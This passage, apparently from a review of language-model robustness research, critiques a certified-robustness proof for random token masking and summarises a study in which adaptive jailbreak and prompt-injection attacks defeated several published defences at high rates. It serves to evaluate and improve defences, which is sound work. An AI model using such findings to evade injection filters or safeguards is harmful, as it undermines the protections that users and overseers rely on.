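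With 70% of the tokens visible, a single changed token is hidden 30% of the time, so $\rho=0.3$. The published condition requires a lead of only 0.4, but the proved condition requires a lead of more than 1.4. Since a lead can't exceed 1, the proof doesn't certify robustness to even one changed token.

Cheng and colleagues present an example as evidence that their bound is tight, but it also shows that the published condition is wrong. In the example, the model is always wrong when it sees a certain trigger token and always right otherwise. On the original request, the right answer has a lead of 1, so the published condition certifies the answer against at least one token change. But if the attacker replaces one token with the trigger, the trigger is visible in 70% of the versions and the majority answer becomes wrong.

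The reported radii are too large even under the published condition. With 70% of tokens visible, 100,000 unanimous votes and the stated 99.9% confidence level, that condition allows at most seven changes, so the reported average radius of 14.6 is impossible. The proved condition requires $\rho > 1/2$, so the model must see fewer than half of the tokens for the proof to cover even one change. With 10% visible, the proof covers at most six changes, but the paper reports a median of 28. At that setting, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, was 34.2%, compared with 67.9% when 70% of tokens were visible.

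The threat model also includes insertions and deletions, but the proof covers only replacements. The measured drop in GCG's success rate doesn't depend on the proof, so it remains valid. However, a stronger attack may succeed more often, particularly since randomly hiding tokens had also disrupted the attack that Chen and colleagues used.

### Language-model defences without certificates

Most claims about language-model defences are based on measured attack success rates. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email or web page. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the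 12.

Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, change the prompt to help the model keep to the user's task. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, the attack success rate against them was as low as 1% with the benchmark's fixed attacks but above 95% with adaptive ones. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96% on the same benchmark. PIGuard, a filter meant to detect injected instructions, was more resistant, but adaptive attacks still succeeded 71% of the time. These rates can't be used to rank all 12 defences because the tests used different benchmarks.

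The results refute empirical claims that these defences are robust, but they don't contradict any proved bound, because the original success rates were only measured under particular attacks. If a defence had a certificate limiting attack success to 5%, a 95% attack success rate within the same threat model would show an error in the proof or its implementation.

This comparison depends on counting successful attacks correctly. Nasr and colleagues warn that automatic judges of harmful output can be unreliable. A judge that labels harmless replies as harmful could make the measured loss higher than the true adversarial loss, so they checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none exploited the scoring.

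More than 500 people also tried to break the defences in a competition. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded in every case.
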